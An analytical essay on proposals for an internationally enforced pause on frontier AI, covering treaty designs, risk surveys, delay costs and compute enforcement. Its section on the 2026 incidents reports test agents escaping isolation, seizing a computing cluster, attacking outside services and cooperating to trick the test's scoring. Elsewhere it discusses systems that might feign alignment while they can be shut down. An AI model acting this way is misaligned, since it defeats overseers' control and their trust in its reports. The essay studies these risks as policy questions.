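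The commentary on that treaty also shows how high the standard is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb anyway. The world has lived with those four exceptions, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare a single superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange, so in their view an AI treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would have failed.

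### Plan A: a slowdown with a pause in the middle

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which proposes a different US–China deal. The scenario shows what its authors think governments should do, which they call Plan A, and in it superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI keeps improving for most of the period, although Semafor describes the proposal as a temporary pause on frontier research.

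The deal in Plan A begins much as MIRI's does. The two governments take joint control of new chips, track down the old ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. But in Plan A, companies then go on training better systems under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. The companies stop in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment for up to ten years, inside data centres built to prevent them from escaping.

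MIRI's researchers would halt before building such systems. They think it would be irresponsible to rely on AI to solve alignment, since early systems may be too weak and stronger ones may be dangerous or only pretend to help. Kokotajlo replies that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion AIs doing research and thinking a hundred times faster than people, provided the AIs are honest. How long the world needs to stop, and so how strong the enforcement has to be, depends a great deal on who is right.

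The plan also aims to finish its work while the deal still holds, on the view that a very long pause probably wouldn't last. Astral Codex Ten lists the reasons: arms control agreements tend to collapse within decades, either side might have hidden about 1.5% of its chips and could make slow progress with them, and better methods will eventually let people train dangerous systems on modest equipment.

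Under Plan A, each country would supervise its own companies, with no global regulator, and could see what the others were doing. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody would profit from the collapse and a renewed race would start from roughly the old position. The countries would settle disagreements about the rules by bargaining. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides.

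*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes this part of the plan. Governments sign agreements so that they can settle disputes without relying on threats, but here each side could wreck much of the other's economy by triggering the destruction of its computers. The essay's author expects both governments to ask how disputes would be handled before that point, and suspects that the gap is deliberate, since any voting rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. A member of the team behind the plan replied that they had discussed how much structure to impose and had deliberately left it loose. He argued that muddling through with full transparency would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't give two suspicious governments much reason to sign.

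Kokotajlo isn't very hopeful that the plan will happen. He and his co-authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance. If it did happen, he would still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, but under current conditions he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. On his numbers, a deal between great powers could remove most of the danger without a single enforcer. He credits the whole package, including the transparency and the AI-assisted research, so his estimates don't measure how much a pause would achieve alone.

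### Starting with middle powers

Both designs start with the two strongest countries, which is a problem if neither wants to act. A coalition could start instead among middle powers, countries that are rich and influential but aren't leading the race. They would sacrifice less by agreeing to stop, since they have little prospect of building superintelligence first, and they would suffer as much as anyone if it went wrong. A few also host firms that the whole industry depends on, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. Such a coalition could ban frontier training at home, work out the inspections, refuse to supply countries that stayed outside, and leave membership open to the United States and China.

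However, a coalition of middle powers would most need to stop the United States and China, the countries it would be least able to fight. China has its own chip designers and factories, and the United States could threaten allies that rely on it for defence. Astral Codex Ten describes the places outside the two superpowers that matter for chips as "client states kept on very short leashes", which suggests that their leverage would last only until Washington or Beijing objected. Middle powers might still get an agreement drafted and tested, and make it easier for the first superpower to sign, but it is hard to see how they could hold both superpowers to it afterwards. MIRI's design leaves some room for them, because the Executive Council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI.

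### How a pause would end

A government deciding whether to join a pause would want to know how it could get out. Finke examined eight international arrangements, from warship limits to ozone protection, and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete and its restrictions would end. They mostly cover how one country can leave early. The treaty limiting missile defences, for example, let either side withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

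The condition for relaxing an AI pause should ideally track the real danger and be easy for everyone to check, but it is hard to get both. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety, and companies would spend the last months preparing to resume development as fast as possible. If governments instead waited for a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause accidents deliberately, and a quiet period under strict limits would be weak evidence of what would happen once those limits were lifted.

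A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, though governments might not accept its verdict. Technical tests are harder to dispute, but a system can pass one and still be unsafe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days.

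Finke would postpone the decision. The first agreement would last five years, while a new organisation wrote the conditions for going further. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Anyone who wanted to resume development could therefore simply refuse to agree and wait. MIRI's version instead favours continuing the pause, since it lasts until the danger has passed and both council members must consent to any fundamental change.

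The two proposals also treat withdrawal very differently. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. MIRI would require twelve months' notice, so that the other members could make sure the departing country didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. The departing country would have to cooperate. A small state probably would, but if the United States were leaving, only China would be strong enough to insist on it.

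### Is a two-member council a single enforcer?

The answer depends partly on which proposal one has in mind, because they distribute power quite differently.

| | Two-member council (MIRI) | Fifteen-member council (the book's treaty draft) | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Each country regulates its own companies |
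| How they settle disputes | Unanimous consent | Usually a majority vote | Bargaining, in which powerful states count for more |
| Can others overrule the United States or China? | No | Yes, on paper | Only by putting pressure on them |

If Brazil wanted to train a model above the limit in MIRI's agreement, it couldn't buy enough chips without accepting monitors, and if it went ahead in secret it would face sanctions and possibly an attack. It would also have no say in amending the rules, which takes only the council's consent. It hardly matters to Brazil whether one government gives the order or two give it together. A council that needs unanimity can only act as one, so someone who accepts step 3 could fairly say that MIRI's agreement creates a single enforcer, even though MIRI doesn't call it one. Plan A is open to a similar charge. Astral Codex Ten expects the other countries to end up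 as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", with a share of the wealth as compensation.

Suppose China started the forbidden training run. The council is supposed to confirm violations, but China sits on it and could withhold consent. The agreement would still let the United States respond on its own evidence, with force in an extreme case. But that would be one nuclear power threatening another, which states already do without a treaty. A single enforcer has to be able to overrule even its strongest members. The council can't do that, so it is an agreement between equals who together dominate everyone else.

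Voting rules alone don't determine whether a council can enforce its decisions. The fifteen-member council would have formal authority over every country, since a majority could order an inspection that both Washington and Beijing opposed. But it would depend on its members for soldiers, and being outvoted by thirteen states wouldn't make the two superpowers obey. It has more formal authority over the strongest states than MIRI's council has, but it is probably less able to enforce its decisions.

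Under such a pause, nearly every state would face a power it could not resist, while the United States and China would comply only out of fear of superintelligence and of each other. Supporters of a single enforcer think those fears aren't enough. But in the earlier illustration, which used a made-up yearly risk, replacing the two great powers with one hegemon only lowered the chance of failure from 68% to 53%. Some people would happily give up that improvement to avoid having a single ruler. In the discussion of Plan A, one defender of the plan argued that a consortium of several governments would be "way less bad than a single global dictator".

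A two-power arrangement could also become a one-power arrangement without any change to the treaty. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI-driven boom in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much, and the United States could ignore China's veto. Plan A tries to prevent this by having both countries limit and monitor their economic growth as well as their AI, with growth capped at one doubling a year. The two powers would therefore have to regulate much more than AI training to stay equals.

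## How severe the risk is, and the case against a global pause

Every way of enforcing a pause would be expensive. Whether a pause is worth it depends on how likely advanced AI is to kill or disempower everyone (step 1 of the claim) and how much of that danger only a worldwide pause would remove (step 2).

### The argument for a very high risk

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their argument has four premises:

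1. Companies train AI systems rather than design them. Nobody writes a system's goals into it, and nobody can reliably read them off its weights afterwards.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well for many reasons. Passing every test doesn't establish that it has the goals its makers intended.
3. AI can become much more capable than people. If such a system had goals that left no room for human welfare, it would have reason to take resources people need and to stop them from interfering, and it would be able to.
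4. Nobody would survive the first serious failure, so nobody could learn from it.

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports the argument that the goals a company sets in training may not remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who has worked on interpreting the internals of trained models, disputes the first premise. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she points out that developers can inspect and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Pause advocates answer that developers can see a trillion numbers without knowing what they do together. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a model, but they can't yet certify that it has no hidden aims.

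Critics of the second premise point out that today's systems mostly do what people ask, often including what people meant but didn't spell out, and that this is some evidence about their successors. Defenders reply that a capable system with other aims would also behave well for as long as people could switch it off. That may be right, but it makes the premise hard to test, because good behaviour would then be almost no evidence against it. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize (not the Barnett at MIRI), complained in 2023 that the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behaved.

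The third premise combines two claims, that AI can get far ahead of people and that being far ahead is enough to defeat them. On the first, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the 25 leading researchers interviewed were divided over whether AI that builds better AI would lead to runaway growth in capability. On the second, sceptics argue that intelligence alone isn't enough, because an AI would need laboratories, factories or weapons, and would face people with AI systems of their own. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, thinks it could get a long way towards defeating people by talking to them, designing viruses and attacking computer networks.

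The usual objection to the fourth premise is that AI improves gradually, so weaker systems will fail first and people will have many chances to learn before a failure could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people survive those early failures only because the systems are weak, and that a fix that worked on a weak system may not work on one strong enough to defeat humanity. Much of the disagreement about severity is over whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which nobody can check yet because no strong system exists.

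### What researchers estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It gathered the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

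In answer to one question, researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median therefore doubled, while the mean, which very high answers pull up, rose much less. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

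The same survey is poor evidence that researchers support a pause. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Only 9% chose much slower, up from 5%. Many researchers evidently think the risk is substantial but still don't favor slowing down.

Some people inside AI companies give similar or higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus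 Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

### Why the answers differ so much

People who estimate the risk are often answering different questions. Hubinger set a limit of ten years, AI Impacts set none, and Williams's 70% applies only if nobody intervenes. They also use different thresholds for a disaster. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* describes a 2026 question from the Forecasting Research Institute about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large.

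Researchers' forecasts about AI can change with the wording of a question, even when the meaning seems the same. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Because their forecasts can shift by 56 years with the phrasing, these researchers probably don't have very firm views about extinction either.

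Risk estimates also depend on who is asked. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience gave an average risk of 50.5% before the discussion. They had chosen to attend, two years had passed since the 2023 survey, and the organisers had added the condition that AI development continued unimpeded. The interviews with Irving and Nanda come from a series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

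AI Impacts could have a similar problem, since nine in ten of the people it wrote to didn't reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions took the existential-risk view for granted. If others like him stayed away, the results are too high. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond to the 2023 survey, the true share who gave at least a 10% risk would have been about 20% instead of 40%. The same correction would lower the 51% in the latest survey to about 26%, which is still a large share.

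Bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less.

Careful people can reach very different estimates because the argument has four premises. Giving each a 56% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, yields a total of about 10%, while giving each 97% yields about 89%. There are no past superintelligences to check these estimates against. Hinton, who thinks 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, also says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The surveys are good evidence that more than a few eccentrics fear extinction, but they can't establish whether the risk is 3% or 30%, and the case for a long pause can depend on that difference.

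### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on hacking tasks in a supposedly isolated environment. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, the agents broke out, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick it, SMARTmania reports.

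This supports the first two premises. Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that would break into another company for a better score, but its training produced them. The incident also suggests that developers might not notice a loss of control immediately. The problem goes beyond one careless company. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less elaborate incidents.

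The incident provides much less support for the third premise. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, so their willingness to hack was unsurprising, and breaking into computers falls far short of killing eight billion people. The agents were pursuing a test score, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone or could have survived a determined effort to shut them down.

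Both sides can cite the incident when arguing about the fourth premise. Those who expect gradual progress would predict a serious failure like this one, which people survived and could study. Pause advocates can answer that the next models will be better at the same things. Hubinger holds both views. He calls the risk from present models low, as quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, but puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. By September, Christiano was more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

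Anyone who thought control problems were imaginary should change their mind after July. People who already expected powerful AI to be hard to control have learned less, mainly that the problem arrived early and involved more cooperation between agents than many expected.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative to the high-risk view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. Better AI methods transform the world only after companies turn them into products and people and institutions change how they work. The second step is slow, particularly in fields where mistakes can kill people.

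This delay is also Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubting an AI takeover. They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. A company would be foolish to put an untested system in charge of something important, and most systems would have to prove themselves in smaller jobs first. Ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring and limits on access could keep people in control even if alignment remained imperfect. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society more resilient to AI accidents and misuse. They oppose trying to limit powerful AI to a few people, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those few made a mistake. They also think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

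Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing makes their position less relaxed than the name "normal technology" suggests. In September 2025 they explained that "normal" doesn't mean minor or predictable. Two months later they published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who expect far more dramatic change. Both groups agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company. So Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a pause depends heavily on their forecast of slow change.

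Pause advocates have two good replies. First, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and banks doesn't slow AI research inside AI companies, which can adopt their own systems the day they finish them. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Second, limiting the power people hand to AI isn't enough if AI can also take power, and the July agents took over a computing cluster that nobody had given them. People may also hand over power carelessly. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that automating more of the economy means giving AI more and more power.

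There is still little sign of the acceleration that would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. IFP reports that Anthropic's Mythos models are on a new, higher trend in the company's own tests, but that Epoch AI, a research institute, had found no recent speed-up in independent tests as of August 2026. Progress could slow if data runs short or if gains in mathematics don't carry over easily to messier work.

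IFP proposes something much narrower than a pause. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to be dangerous and set thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research, or to putting existing AI to use. Progress might still be much faster than today. IFP's main worry is that if the government does nothing, a frightened public could later demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. The plan would suit someone who takes step 1 seriously but isn't convinced of step 2. A pause advocate would object that a company may cross a threshold before anyone can measure a danger this new.

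### Safety research and unused computing power

Belrose's first argument against a pause is that alignment researchers make progress by trying a method on a real model, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting it. For years before capable language models existed, they had little to experiment on, and she thinks a pause would return them to a similar position. They would still have the models built before the pause, but they couldn't find problems that appear only in stronger ones.

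A reader of Astral Codex Ten describes a worse scenario, in which the United States and China both secretly cheat on a pause. Safety researchers would be left with the last public models, which would resemble the governments' models less and less.

Pause advocates reply that existing models already have more unsolved problems than researchers can handle. A case of hundreds of agents cooperating to cheat on a test could keep a safety team busy for years. If researchers can't explain or prevent that behavior, they will mostly find more dangerous versions of the same problem in better models.

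Both sides have some trouble being consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, but weak systems are all anyone would have during a pause. This may be one reason MIRI wants the option of stopping for decades. Belrose is more confident that lessons carry over, which makes it less clear why researchers would need the newest models. Her argument fits best with developing AI for a while and stopping just before it becomes dangerous, as Plan A would, but that requires someone to recognise that moment when it comes.

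Her second argument is that a pause could create a "hardware overhang". If a pause stops large training runs but companies keep making chips, unused computing power builds up. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, so AI improves in one big step instead of many small ones, and society gets no experience with the systems in between. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. After a five-year pause, the same budget would pay for four times as much training. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the combined increase in effective computing power would be almost a thousandfold.

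Most technologies don't seem to build up this kind of backlog. One reader on the AI Impacts blog suggests this is because progress in most fields depends on research into the technology itself, so it stops when the research stops. AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

This is a strong objection to a pause that covers only training. It is weaker against MIRI's agreement, which would also monitor or close chip factories and restrict research on algorithms. The research limits matter so much because, in the example, algorithms account for a factor of 243 and chips for a factor of 4. Governments could also end a pause by raising the training limit gradually. Overhang is therefore mainly a reason to make a pause broad and lift it slowly. But a broader pause is harder to agree on and enforce, and Belrose and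 Matthew Barnett fear that a long one would require something like a global police state.

### What delay costs

Barnett also objects that a pause would harm people alive today. If advanced AI could cure the diseases of old age, everyone who died during the pause would have lost the chance to be saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

Bostrom (2026) models this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, a common comparison, because everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough. He deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist.

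The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

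which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends a great deal on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

The world could also build superintelligence after a delay, so the next version assumes that safety research reduces the risk during the wait. The table gives the wait that maximises life expectancy, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The percentages at the top are relative, so at 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year.

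| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 6.8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, waiting one year reduces the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. But in the model, one person in 40 dies each year. Those people would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch and living for centuries, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of that by about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains five points and loses only about 1.25, so a much longer delay is worthwhile. The best time to launch is then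 after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%.

The best length of wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year matches an average of 40 years left to live, but it is much too high for the next few years, because most people alive are young or middle-aged. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population each year. At that rate, the first year of waiting in the 20% case would still gain two points but lose only 0.6. The best wait would be roughly a decade instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be around 6 or 7%. Discounting future years by 3% a year, to reflect a preference for sooner benefits, also lengthens the wait, from the original eight months to 2.6 years.

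Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is probably late. Once researchers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, they can study that system and use its help, so he expects safety to improve very fast for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then wait between a few months and a few years. He also models safety tests, but assumes they could only tell a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A late pause still requires the leading developer to have time to stop, which it wouldn't have in a close race.

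Bostrom lists many ways an earlier pause could go wrong, apart from the lives lost to delay. People might decide that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to the military or to less careful countries. A temporary stop could become permanent, because there is always a reason to wait a little longer. He thinks rivalry would normally prevent endless postponement, and that the danger is greater when a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. This counts against the case for a single enforcer, whose supporters want to end that rivalry.

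### What the model leaves out

Many readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it ignores future generations. One commenter compares the paper to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. By the same reasoning, the commenter argues, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of living forever. The commenter adds that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily and nobody died early.

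Another commenter doubts that people care so much about the distant future, because they are having fewer children than ever and survey participants who are asked directly don't rate extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom replies that he doesn't consider the narrow view the whole truth and wanted to see what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. In 2003 he argued the other way, that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worth it when they lower existential risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

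People also disagree about timing because their personal interests differ. The old and the sick have less time to wait, so on Bostrom's model they should want superintelligence sooner than the young do. Whoever decides may not weigh everyone's interests equally. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish decision-makers should accept more risk. Better safety methods might tempt them to launch earlier, which would undo part of the safety gain.

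### How much risk each position needs

For anyone who counts only people alive today, the deaths expected during a pause give a rough minimum for how much it must reduce the risk of extinction. At current rates, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause, or just under 4% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, an assumption that favors critics of a pause, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by about four percentage points. Over 20 years, about 15% of the population would die, so a pause that long could be justified only if the risk started above 15%.

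| Position | Risk of catastrophe it needs |
|---|---|
| Survival depends mainly on a pause | More than about 50% without a pause and far less with one, with no other measure achieving most of the reduction |
| MIRI's case for a halt | 10% is more than enough, if the halt removes much of it |
| A five-year pause, counting only people alive now | At least 4% |
| A 20-year pause, counting only people alive now | At least 15% |
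| A pause of either length, counting future generations | Possibly below 1%, if the pause creates less existential risk than it removes |
| IFP's targeted limits | No fixed figure; restrictions begin when automated research crosses a danger threshold |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to a pause | No fixed figure; AI must spread slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to work |

The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a risk of 10%. On these figures, that could justify a five-year pause for the sake of people alive today if the pause removed a little over a third of the risk. It couldn't justify a 20-year pause unless future generations also counted. But a single enforcer would have the most to add in a 20-year pause. Someone with the median estimate who cares mainly about people alive now therefore has little reason to want a single enforcer, even if steps 1 and 2 are true for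 a shorter pause.

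## How long a pause could hold and how intrusive enforcement would become

A pause can hold as long as building dangerous AI takes something governments can find and control. It now takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed, so a pause that a handful of governments could enforce in its first year might require inspectors in every country by its tenth. This is the main reason to think the need for a single enforcer grows with time.

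People disagree about how long a pause would have to last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that AI can be built safely. Lifland answers that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a pause of a year or two, the easiest kind to enforce, wouldn't be enough.

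### The chip supply chain

Only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Shipping them takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an opinion piece in Mint, and their mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. TSMC, which manufactures almost all advanced processors, also dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. The three firms that make that memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Refined rare earths and very pure quartz also come from only a few places.

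The governments that host these firms could therefore cut off new chips without any authority above them. Koopmanschap and Barten think these governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed, because there are so few factories (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). To escape this control, a country would have to reproduce the whole supply chain at home. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that China has come closest. It can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. Peter Barnett of MIRI says new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

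Chips that companies have already bought are a harder problem. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and the research institute Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Governments would also have to find the buildings. Facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller ones are much harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Deliberately hidden facilities might escape notice even at 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. These limits rest largely on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI came to need less computing power, efforts to find hidden chips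 would fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would work for longer.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on compute

Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is 500 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Someone has 16 H100s, the most that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and suppose that training uses 40% of that. In a year, the 16 chips perform

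16 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is too little by a factor of about 2,500. If better algorithms divide the requirement by r each year, a year of training on these chips will be enough after

t = ln(2,500) / ln(r) years

Nobody knows r well. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60, drawing on work by Ho and by Scher. The low end is the figure Scher and colleagues used for the MIRI agreement. The table shows both ends of the range, two values in between, and what happens if someone has kept more chips than the rules allow.

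| Unmonitored H100s | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 16 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.1 years | 4.4 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |

The starting figure of 5 × 10^26 is a guess, but it affects the times less than the rate does. If the capability initially required ten times as much computing, the times would lengthen by 2.1 years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

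All these times assume that research continues at its past pace and that whoever has the chips also has the latest methods. A pause would probably slow research a lot, so the table describes a pause that limits chips but not research.

Such a pause would also eventually permit training runs large enough to produce the capability. At r = 3, a legal, monitored run of 10^24 FLOP would be enough after 5.7 years. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but to keep it equally strict they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which is below the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. The allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to about a fifteenth of one chip, so the rules would cover ordinary computers.

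### From controlling chips to controlling research

Governments could avoid this by slowing research. For 16 chips to remain harmless for 20 years in the example, algorithms would have to improve by no more than about 48% a year. For 50 years, the limit would be 17% a year. Even the lowest estimate of recent progress is a threefold improvement each year, or 200%.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need limits on research, like those in MIRI's draft, to restrain AI for more than a few months. To enforce these limits, officials could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government with no secret project might still refuse to let foreigners inspect its classified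 laboratories.

Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research, and officials would then have to check what people use AI for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would scan users' prompts, the models' answers and their use of other tools for signs of forbidden research. Officials could rely on it only if it ran on nearly all the relevant groups of chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Inspecting data centres affects a few companies, but this software would scan what millions of people typed. Whoever controlled it could also look for other things, which is one reason to ask whether an enforcer could be trusted.

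MIRI's researchers warn that a pause would also be much harder to police if it began only after someone had trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Governments couldn't easily prove to one another that they had deleted every copy.

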